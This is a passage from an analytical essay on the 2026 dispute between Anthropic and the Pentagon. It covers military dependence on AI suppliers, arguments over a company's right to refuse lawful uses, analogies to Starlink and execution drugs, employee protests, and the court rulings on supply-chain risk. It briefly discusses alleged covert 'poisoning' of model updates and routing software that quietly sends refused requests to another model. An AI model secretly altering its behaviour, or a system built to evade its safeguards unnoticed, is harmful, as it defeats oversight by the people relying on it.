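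Microsoft cut off the unit seven weeks after the first report. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft enforced its rule on its own service but probably did not end the surveillance.

### Dependence and replaceable models

A buyer sees the same safeguards as a danger. In his memo of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Once it became clear that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version. They said Anthropic could secretly shape a model in advance to reflect its moral views. Part of the litigation concerns whether that would count as manipulation.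 The district court replied that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would.

Michael's general worry is still reasonable. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, which can miss behaviour that only unusual prompts trigger. His worry also applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. The court cleared Anthropic of having secret access largely because the company had no control over Claude Gov. That lack of control also meant that Anthropic's red lines depended on the Pentagon's good faith. OpenAI says it can change its filters at will, which makes its red lines easier to enforce but also gives it some of the power that Michael feared Anthropic had.

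Wei and Shu describe how a supplier can restrict an army without meaning any harm. The supplier may build refusals into the model, or issue an update that changes which requests the model accepts. If it suspends access or raises the price, an army that has organised its work around that model has little choice but to accept the change. Officers may also be unable to work out why the model did not answer. Over time, they may come to expect only what the model readily does.

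To prevent this, Wei and Shu would have the state own everything around the model. State-owned software would send each task to one of several models and convert the answers into a common format, so that no later step depended on one company's product. The state would also set the rules on permitted uses, keep the logs, decide when to change versions and be able to return to an old one. People would approve any action with serious consequences. Wei and Shu would test such a system by whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification. Their paper is the public outline of a proprietary system and does not include building or testing the design, so it is unclear how much performance an army would lose by switching models. Instructions and checks that work well with one model often need reworking for another.

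In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on securing the intellectual property rights it needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). It also has agreements with eight companies for classified networks, described in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). These give it alternative suppliers, although the companies' models may not be interchangeable.

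Replaceable models would reduce a developer's bargaining power, because the Pentagon could ignore a threat to leave. Officials would also have less reason to punish a developer for refusing, since the refusal would no longer endanger an operation. If OpenAI's filter blocked an analyst's request, the routing software could send it to Grok or another model within seconds. OpenAI would have kept its model out of the work, and the analyst might never notice the refusal.

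## Whether a company may refuse its government

A developer that runs its own filters may be able to stop the Pentagon from using its model for some lawful task. Whether it has a right to do so is a moral and political question, and people who argued about it in 2026 often meant different kinds of refusal.

### Declining, setting conditions and withdrawing

A company can decline a government contract, as Google did when it let its Project Maven contract lapse. It can accept a contract on condition that the buyer not use the product for certain purposes, as Anthropic did. It can also withdraw a product that the buyer already depends on, as Microsoft did when it withdrew services from Unit 8200.

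Hardly anyone disputes that a company may decline government business. Thayer (2026) gave the view of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the Trump administration's position, writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". Former national security officials on the other side agreed. In a court brief excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, they wrote that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, and that the Pentagon may buy something else. Hegseth, however, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

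Nobody at Anthropic claimed a right to withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* that the contract did not let the company suddenly cut off the military's access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

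The dispute was therefore about conditions, but Pentagon officials feared that Anthropic might go from setting conditions to withdrawing its AI. The executive's comment that Michael held against Anthropic probably concerned the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Palantir afterwards whether the military had used its AI. According to Semafor, a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had objected. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority still counted the episode against the company, writing that it left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". A supplier that sets conditions has good reason to ask how its product is being used, even though a customer at war can understandably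 hear the question as a warning.

### The argument from democratic authority

Trump wrote on 27 February that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as WFMD reported. Thayer objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". These statements share an argument:

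1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint answer to the public for how the country fights.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use of its product has a veto over lawful military operations.
3. No private company should have such a veto.

It would follow that a company selling to the armed forces should allow every lawful use.

The first premise is weakest for secret programmes, because voters cannot punish a president for a classified database they have never heard of. The Pentagon also writes many of the rules itself. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Emil Michael described a process in which Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations. On autonomous weapons, however, he pointed only to the department's own regulations.

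Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, responds with the good point that nobody elected Amodei. Thompson admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance and wants new laws and stronger oversight. Secrecy is a reason for Congress to watch more closely, but it doesn't make a chief executive accountable. Amodei partly agrees, and argued in an interview on 28 February that Congress should set the limits (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). He and Thompson disagree about what a company should do in the meantime.

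Wiblin adds that the public seems to want the restrictions. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. This makes it harder to argue that executives imposed the red lines on an unwilling country. But public support doesn't give any particular company the authority to draw them, and the same people might answer differently about a specific weapon.

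The second premise depends on how easily the military can do without the product. If the Pentagon can use another model, Anthropic's refusal makes the operation harder but does not stop it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. But Claude was then the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, and Michael later said the extent of the dependence had come as a shock. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reported in mid-March that the Pentagon was still using Claude within Anthropic's terms and offering senior leaders extensions beyond the six-month phase-out where needed. So "veto" described Anthropic's position fairly for a few months. It became much less accurate once the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, unless those companies all adopted the same limits.

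Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, has defended the third premise most energetically. He told the New York Post that a defence company that goes beyond what elected leaders decide wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Luckey also argues that even a condition that looks innocent involves policy decisions. If a contract bans targeting innocent civilians, somebody has to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If it allows autonomous weapons only for defence, somebody has to decide whether a carrier group off a hostile coast is defensive.

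Wiblin replies that Luckey treats two different things as "democracy". Democracy requires that the public choose its leaders and that those leaders decide on national security, but not that private people supply their labour and products for any purpose the government names. A citizen who declines to build a weapon has not overruled the voters, who can still have someone else build it.

This seems right about declining, but it doesn't answer Luckey's worry about vague conditions. A company that interprets "defensive" during a war is making military policy. It can avoid much of this by choosing conditions that both sides can apply in advance without knowing about any operation, such as OpenAI's exclusion of whole intelligence agencies. Luckey also weakened his principle when he told Axios that somebody "probably could have gotten something equivalent to those policies" with more tact. If a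 more diplomatic company could have gotten an equivalent deal, such limits must be compatible with self-government.

Michael doesn't oppose limits in principle either. In February he said, "We want guardrails," but he wanted them "tuned for military applications". He also objected that a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things". That is a reasonable objection for a buyer to make, and it is a reason for the department to buy from another company.

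### Thompson's argument from power

Thompson's main argument applies to any state, democratic or not. Amodei has said that selling advanced chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI becomes as powerful as this comparison implies, a company that controls it is building a rival to the state, and no state will tolerate one. Thompson concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or else expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

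This may well be correct as a prediction, but Wiblin objects that Thompson moves from what a powerful government will do to what people should accept. He also doubts that fear of a rival power explains what happened in February. A government with that fear would presumably have worried about every frontier developer and asked Congress for new powers. The government instead punished one company over contract terms and signed with its competitors, who were building the same technology.

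Another passage in Thompson's essay is hard to reconcile with his position. Writing about the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, he says one might have hoped that telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. Those companies were also unelected, and the government believed its programmes were lawful. Anyone who wishes they had resisted must accept that a private firm may sometimes refuse to help with something officials consider legal.

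### The argument for refusing

The opposing argument starts from the company's position instead of the government's:

1. A seller may choose what it sells and on what terms.
2. The maker of a complicated product knows best how it fails.
3. A company shares responsibility for harm that it could foresee its product would help to cause.
4. A use can be legal and still be wrong.

A company may therefore refuse some lawful uses, and sometimes ought to.

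Sellers cannot always choose their customers. The law requires railways to carry passengers they dislike and power companies to serve whole districts. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that Anthropic took on a similar duty by selling into the defence system and presenting itself as indispensable. She complains that the company wants to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it".

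But legislatures placed those duties on railways and power companies, usually in return for protections such as a monopoly or regulated prices. If Congress thinks frontier AI is a service of that kind, it can pass a law. Anthropic also sold Claude with its conditions already in the contract, so the Pentagon knew about them when it began to depend on the model. O'Neill's point does establish a duty of fair notice. A company that has encouraged an army to rely on it should not surprise the army with new restrictions.

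Anthropic's expertise is a weaker ground for refusal than the company sometimes suggests. Anthropic knows how Claude behaves, but the Pentagon knows what it wants Claude to do and how much harm a mistake would cause. SecurityWeek reported that Michael gave the example of a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and asked who could oppose it. Even a fairly unreliable system might be worth using there, because the alternative is worse and the targets are machines. A developer that knows how its system fails has good reason to warn the customer and insist on tests. It has reason to refuse when the customer won't take the warning seriously or when mistakes would harm people who never agreed to the risk. Amodei said in his February statement that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous systems more reliable and that the Pentagon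 had not accepted.

A company's expertise also doesn't justify the other red line, on surveillance of Americans, because Amodei would worry more about a model that profiled every American flawlessly than about one that made mistakes.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the fullest statement of shared responsibility. Under the principles, a company should not cause or contribute to human rights abuses. It should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through a customer, even if it did not contribute to them. It should use its influence over the customer, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. This responsibility applies in addition to national law, whether or not the state meets its own duties.

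The principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them as such, but they describe Anthropic's conduct quite well, since a contractual ban is a standard way to gain influence over a customer. If the Pentagon used a general-purpose model for unlawful surveillance without the developer's knowledge, the developer would probably only be linked to the abuse. It would be much closer to contributing to the abuse if it had retrained the model for the task and sent engineers to install it.

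One objection is that this responsibility has no natural limit, since the firm that supplies the Pentagon's electricity also helps it run Claude. A workable answer is to judge responsibility by how specific the product is to the harm and how much the supplier knew. Electricity is the same whatever the Pentagon does with it, and the power company cannot separate the harmful uses from the rest.

A more practical objection is that refusing achieves nothing if a competitor takes the contract. OpenAI defended its own deal partly on these grounds, saying that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models", that it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI labs, and that its agreement had better safeguards than Anthropic's. Whether this justifies taking part depends on the safeguards. A supplier that takes the contract and keeps its model from profiling civilians does more good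 than one that refuses, but if its safeguards fail, it is no better than the competitor that would have taken its place. Even when refusing would not change the outcome, most people think it matters who does a wrong. For example, a doctor can sensibly refuse to torture a prisoner even if another doctor is available to do it.

Few people deny that some lawful acts are wrong, but Thompson asks what standard should determine what the military may do if the law doesn't. Citizens disagree about morality, and they settle their disagreements through elections and legislation, not by deferring to a company executive's conscience. This is a good argument about what the government may do, but it doesn't settle what others must help it do. Many countries that conscript soldiers excuse conscientious objectors, even though the war is lawful and the objectors may be mistaken about it.

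The people who run a company and work for it have consciences, even though the company itself does not and its executives also answer to investors. The case for letting them refuse the state is strong as long as the state can get what it needs elsewhere, and it weakens as the state comes to depend on them.

### Aircraft limits, execution drugs and Starlink

An aircraft's flight manual sets limits such as a maximum speed and weight. For an airliner, the regulator approves these limits and pilots must follow them by law. The armed forces generally decide for themselves whether a military aircraft is fit to fly. If the manufacturer warns that the wings may fail beyond a certain load, a commander can still accept the risk.

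The comparison with aircraft makers supports Anthropic in advising that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but it gives less support to a contractual ban on that use. Two differences favour the AI developer. An air force can measure the strength of a wing as well as the manufacturer can, but nobody has an equally dependable test of how a language model will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Also, a pilot who exceeds a load limit mostly endangers the crew, while a model that misidentifies a target endangers strangers. The ban on surveillance is closer to an aircraft maker forbidding the use of its bombers against cities, which would be an objection to the use itself rather than a warning about the aircraft's limits.

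Drug makers have refused to supply US states with drugs for executions, even though capital punishment was lawful in those states and elected legislatures had approved it. In 2016 Pfizer announced that it would sell seven drugs only through distributors that agreed not to resell them for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they wanted the drugs for patients. More than twenty other companies had already adopted restrictions. In 2018, hours before a scheduled execution in Nevada, another manufacturer, Alvogen, persuaded a judge to stop the state from using its sedative.

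Companies already set moral conditions on lawful government uses of their products, as drug manufacturers do when they refuse to supply executions. Few people think these refusals have made states such as Nevada undemocratic. But separate refusals can add up to something like a veto. Once nearly all the approved manufacturers had refused, some states postponed executions, and Justice Alito complained in a 2015 hearing about a "guerrilla war against the death penalty". States then passed secrecy laws to protect their suppliers, bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, or changed the method. Alabama first used nitrogen gas in January 2024. Opponents of the companies can fairly say that some prisoners died more painfully as a result. A government that loses a careful AI supplier might likewise turn to a less careful one. The analogy is weakest on urgency, because an army may have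 only minutes to act, while a state can delay an execution for years.

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, is the hard case for anyone who defends refusal. Ukraine's army came to depend on it within weeks of the Russian invasion. In September 2022 Musk declined to extend coverage to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to guide sea drones against the Russian fleet. He later said that SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war, and that he would have obeyed an order from the American president. Walter Isaacson's biography reported that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage over parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022, and that troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

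There was at least a case for Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea, a new use that he thought might widen the war, though he relied on his own guess about Russia's reaction. If Reuters was right that service was suddenly cut during an advance, that was far worse, because soldiers' lives depended on a service that one man could remove. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave a government some formal say over the terms.

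A rule against sudden withdrawal should probably have an exception. If a supplier learned that its product was helping to carry out a massacre, it could not reasonably continue for six months to ensure a smooth transition. Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 was easier to justify than cutting off a service used in battle would have been, because losing cloud storage did not leave soldiers without communications under fire.

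### Where the companies' leaders stand

Several leaders whose companies now supply armed forces once promised to stay away from autonomous weapons. In July 2018 Musk and DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed a pledge from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from technology. They promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's leaders reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes or surveillance.

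Hassabis publicly changed his mind in the February 2025 post that defended Google's decision to drop its weapons exclusion. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the exclusion in 2018 but has since changed his position too. He has also become less patient with dissent. In April 2024, after Google dismissed staff who had occupied offices over a cloud contract with Israel, he told employees that work was not a place to fight over disruptive issues. Google reached a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026.

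Musk has given less explanation for a bigger change. By February 2026 his companies were reportedly competing in a Pentagon contest to develop voice commands for swarms of autonomous drones. A swarm need not be a lethal autonomous weapon, so this may not break the 2018 pledge, but it seems inconsistent with the spirit in which he signed it. His refusal over Crimea suggests he believes a supplier may decline a request, at least from a foreign army.

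Suleyman now leads Microsoft's effort to build its own frontier models. When an employee interrupted his speech at the company's anniversary event in April 2025 to protest against its work for Israel, he said that he heard her. Microsoft dismissed her days later. In February 2019, after staff objected to a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, chief executive Satya Nadella said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Microsoft has mostly followed this policy, but in 2025 it withheld services from a unit of a democracy's army. It also backed Anthropic's challenge to the designation, as Wiblin notes.

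Mark Zuckerberg has said little about limits. In May 2025 he said he was proud to work with Luckey's Anduril on headsets for soldiers. Meta had released its Llama models for anyone to download, so he had in practice given up the power to refuse. Arthur Mensch of Mistral has made customers' independence a selling point. He tells European governments that they should not depend on foreign suppliers who could cut off their access, and Mistral lets customers run its models on their own machines. Mistral partnered with the German defence company Helsing in February 2025, and France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral in January 2026. Because Mensch's approach puts the government's independence first, any limits Mistral set on use would depend on its contracts and on refusals trained into the model.

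Amodei is more favourable to military AI than his dispute with the Pentagon might suggest. In a February statement, he called partly autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He also told CBS that an army of drones without human soldiers raises a question of oversight (replayed by WBUR, 2026). His conduct has matched his words fairly closely. Anthropic accepted the loss of the contract rather than drop its last two restrictions. In April, while suing the Pentagon, it briefed officials on its new Mythos model and gave government partners access to it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

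Altman's position has changed more often. In April 2025 he said he did not expect to help develop weapons in the foreseeable future but would not rule it out. OpenAI was by then working with Anduril on defences against drones. On 26 February 2026 he told staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and the next day he signed a deal with the Pentagon. In early March he admitted that he had rushed the deal and that it looked opportunistic. He also told employees that they did not get to choose which military operations were good, which is close to Hegseth's view. Yet OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, even though the designation hurt a competitor.

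OpenAI has since moved closer to the armed forces. On 2 November it appointed Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, to advise it on national security. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the hire as part of a trend towards defence projects. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that it could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. OpenAI's published principles are separate from the restrictions in its Pentagon contract, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out, so they may reassure outsiders less than they seem to.

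### Letters, a court brief and resignations

Employees can refuse as individuals, and their moral claim to do so is in some ways stronger than their company's, because they literally have consciences and one engineer who leaves can't veto anything. Their influence comes from acting in numbers and from having skills the company can't easily replace.

In late February 2026, as Hegseth's deadline approached, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon's demands on domestic surveillance and on killing without human oversight. They believed the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the others would give in. Their reasoning was sound, because the government can easily get around a single refusal. But a joint refusal by the few companies able to supply such models would also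 have been much closer to the private veto that Thayer describes. The signatories could answer that they were asking for only two limits, and that Congress could override both by law.

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within about a day. Its own staff joined the backlash that followed, after which OpenAI added its clauses on surveillance, so the protests may have improved the wording. Protests at Google achieved less. In late April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, and reports that Google had agreed to such work appeared almost immediately. A petition had been enough to end a contract in 2018, but that contract was small, and Google then had no rivals competing to put language models on classified networks.

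Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, filing a brief at the D.C. Circuit on 13 March "in their personal capacities", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group of more than thirty, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had filed a similar brief in California days earlier. They argued that punishing Anthropic would harm the whole American industry and discourage open discussion of AI's risks. With few laws in place, they wrote, the limits that developers set are an important safeguard. Their support is more telling than that of Anthropic's customers or investors because their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Opposing the designation is still easier than endorsing the red lines, since one could think both that Anthropic was wrong to refuse and that the government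 was wrong to punish it.

A few people resigned, including Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work and left on 7 March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than they got. She objected mainly to how hastily the decision was made and did not argue that OpenAI should stay out of national security. Staff also resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work. Resigning spares someone from taking part, but it can make the company less cautious, because the people who object most are the first to go. Those who stay can ask for something more durable than a letter, such as the right to transfer off military projects without penalty, which a company could grant without restricting the Pentagon.

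## What a government can do to a developer that refuses

A government that cannot get the terms it wants from a developer can buy from someone else or take harsher measures against the developer. Between 24 February and 5 March 2026, the Trump administration used or threatened nearly every measure available against a supplier under American law, as well as one that the law does not provide for. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the administration could exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

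### Five measures in order of severity

| Measure | Effect on the developer | Legal basis | Use against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy elsewhere | Loses future sales | A buyer's ordinary freedom | The Pentagon signed with OpenAI on 27 February and with others later |
| End the contract | Loses present sales too | The terms of the contract | Accounts differ |
| Exclude the product | Cannot supply the agency, even through another contractor | Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, or section 4713 of title 41 | Ordered on 3 March under both |
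| Bar contractors from dealing with the firm | Loses private customers and perhaps its own suppliers | None that the government could name | Announced on 27 February |
| Compel supply | Must serve the government, perhaps on the government's terms | Defense Production Act | Threatened on 24 February |

In Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on most points but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. But the First Amendment limits that choice. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that it protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking on public issues. At the hearing in Anthropic's case, the government's lawyer was asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and was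 "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled them, but months later the government's lawyers argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

Exclusion goes further than ending a contract because it also applies to other companies' contracts. If the Pentagon excludes Claude, a software firm can't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon, but it can still use Claude for a bank. Agencies usually bar a bad contractor through debarment, which gives the firm notice and a chance to respond. The Yale Journal on Regulation contrasts ordinary procurement channels like this with section 4713, which agencies have rarely used.

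A government could ruin a developer by barring military contractors from all dealings with it. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also supply much of the computing power Anthropic needs. An order barring military contractors from dealing with Anthropic would, if taken literally, have made both companies choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Compelled supply might cost a developer less money than a boycott, but it is more severe in that it takes away the developer's ability to refuse. A company under boycott can still refuse if it accepts the losses.

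Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president give a government order priority, so that the supplier must accept it and fill it before other customers' orders. A supplier that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. Trump invoked the Act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators.

The Defense Production Act is better suited to moving an order up a factory's queue than to settling a dispute over terms. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the Pentagon and objected only to two uses. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may generally reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term. The Pentagon could have answered that Anthropic had already negotiated special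 terms for the military, so the last two restrictions were no more regular than those it had dropped. An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend than an order to drop the two restrictions, since a retrained model is arguably a new product that Anthropic did not already supply. No court had to decide because the Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Act.

### Dangerous and essential at once

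At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it rejected "all lawful uses". He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to designate the company as essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei objected in his public statement that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Lin agreed, and took the threat to compel Anthropic as evidence that the Pentagon did not believe its own warnings.

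The threats are easier to reconcile if the danger was Anthropic's restrictions on how Claude could be used. The Pentagon could consider Claude essential and still think it dangerous to let Anthropic decide when the military can use it. Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude or switching to another model would both address that worry. But the Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. If it believed that, compelling the company to supply Claude would have been reckless, because Anthropic would still be training the model. The contradiction therefore weakens the sabotage claim much more than the complaint about restrictions.

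### From the announcement to the removal of Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for the phase-out and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could do any business with the company, though Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

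Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration took Claude off the platform through which it offers AI models to other agencies. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The housing finance regulator, which has no role in warfare, also dropped Claude.

The Pentagon wrote its justification after the announcement. Michael produced his four-page risk memo one working day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed a formal determination based on both section 3252 and section 4713 on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, the same day Michael wrote to Amodei that they were close to a deal.

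The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that period ended on 1 September. Judge Lin had blocked the designation under section 3252 and both social media orders on 26 March, but the removal could continue under section 4713, which only the D.C. Circuit can review. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that all three judges issued the order. One of them, Karen Henderson, later sided with Anthropic.

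By autumn the Pentagon had therefore spent half a year removing Claude from its systems. Some units may have kept it longer, since senior leaders could get extensions. Meanwhile, other officials were bringing Anthropic back into government. Lin cited April news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the company's Mythos model.

### Judge Lin's ruling

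On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She considered the two social media orders and the designation under section 3252 together.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

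Lin found the motive in the government's statements. Hegseth complained in his post of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions, by contrast, had been in force for two years. In that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and recorded no concern about its place in the supply chain.

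The government's lawyers also weakened their defence by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have been enough for Anthropic to avoid the penalties, which made it harder to attribute the penalties to its refusal.

Lin held that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and hear a reply before acting. In a reply, the company could have explained that it had no remote access to Claude on military systems. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before labelling it a Chinese military company.

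Congress passed the law behind Section 3252 in 2010, when it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law against hidden acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. Hegseth asserted that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

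The government had the most trouble defending the order barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorised the order and argued that Hegseth could not have meant it literally, but he never withdrew it. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, finding that the company had not argued it fully enough.

### What it means to "manipulate" a product

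On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce" an unwanted function, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, in order to monitor, disrupt or "deny" its use.

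The case depended on the meanings of "manipulate" and "deny". The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Under these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to behave in a certain way, and denies a function when the trained model turns down a request. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but finding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

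Henderson concluded that the Act did not cover Anthropic, though the Clearinghouse's summary of the case mistakenly reports the opposite. She thought the terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" showed that the manipulation Congress had in mind was "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also relied on the Act's legislative history. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise uses that history to criticise the majority for depending on a dictionary.

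The text gives some support to both sides. The majority can point out that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb. Congress could also have copied the 2010 wording, but it wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Judges usually assume that Congress changes the wording because it means to change the law.

But a vague phrase at the end of a list, such as "otherwise manipulate", normally takes its meaning from the items before it. The change to "any person" could just have spared the government from proving whom a saboteur worked for. Congress also passed the Act a year after the government ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian firm Kaspersky, so it was thinking about hidden threats from suppliers. Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the majority's covers almost everything a software company does. For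 example, the majority's reading would cover a firm that sells a spreadsheet program with a licence for 500 users and designs it to block any more.

To exclude the spreadsheet lawfully, the Pentagon would also have to find that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But courts readily defer to the Pentagon on these judgments, so the definition of a supply chain risk should itself limit what the Pentagon can exclude.

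The two readings differ on restrictions that a supplier discloses. Suppose a radar maker hides code that switches its radar off during an attack on a particular country. All three judges would presumably call that a supply chain risk. If the maker printed the same limit in its brochure, the majority's definitions would still cover it, but Henderson's would not. Anthropic's red lines are harder to classify because they existed only in the contract. A contract clause does not arrange or control anything inside a model, so the majority needed a link between Anthropic's refusal and how Claude works.

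### The reasoning about model updates

The majority found this link in training. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

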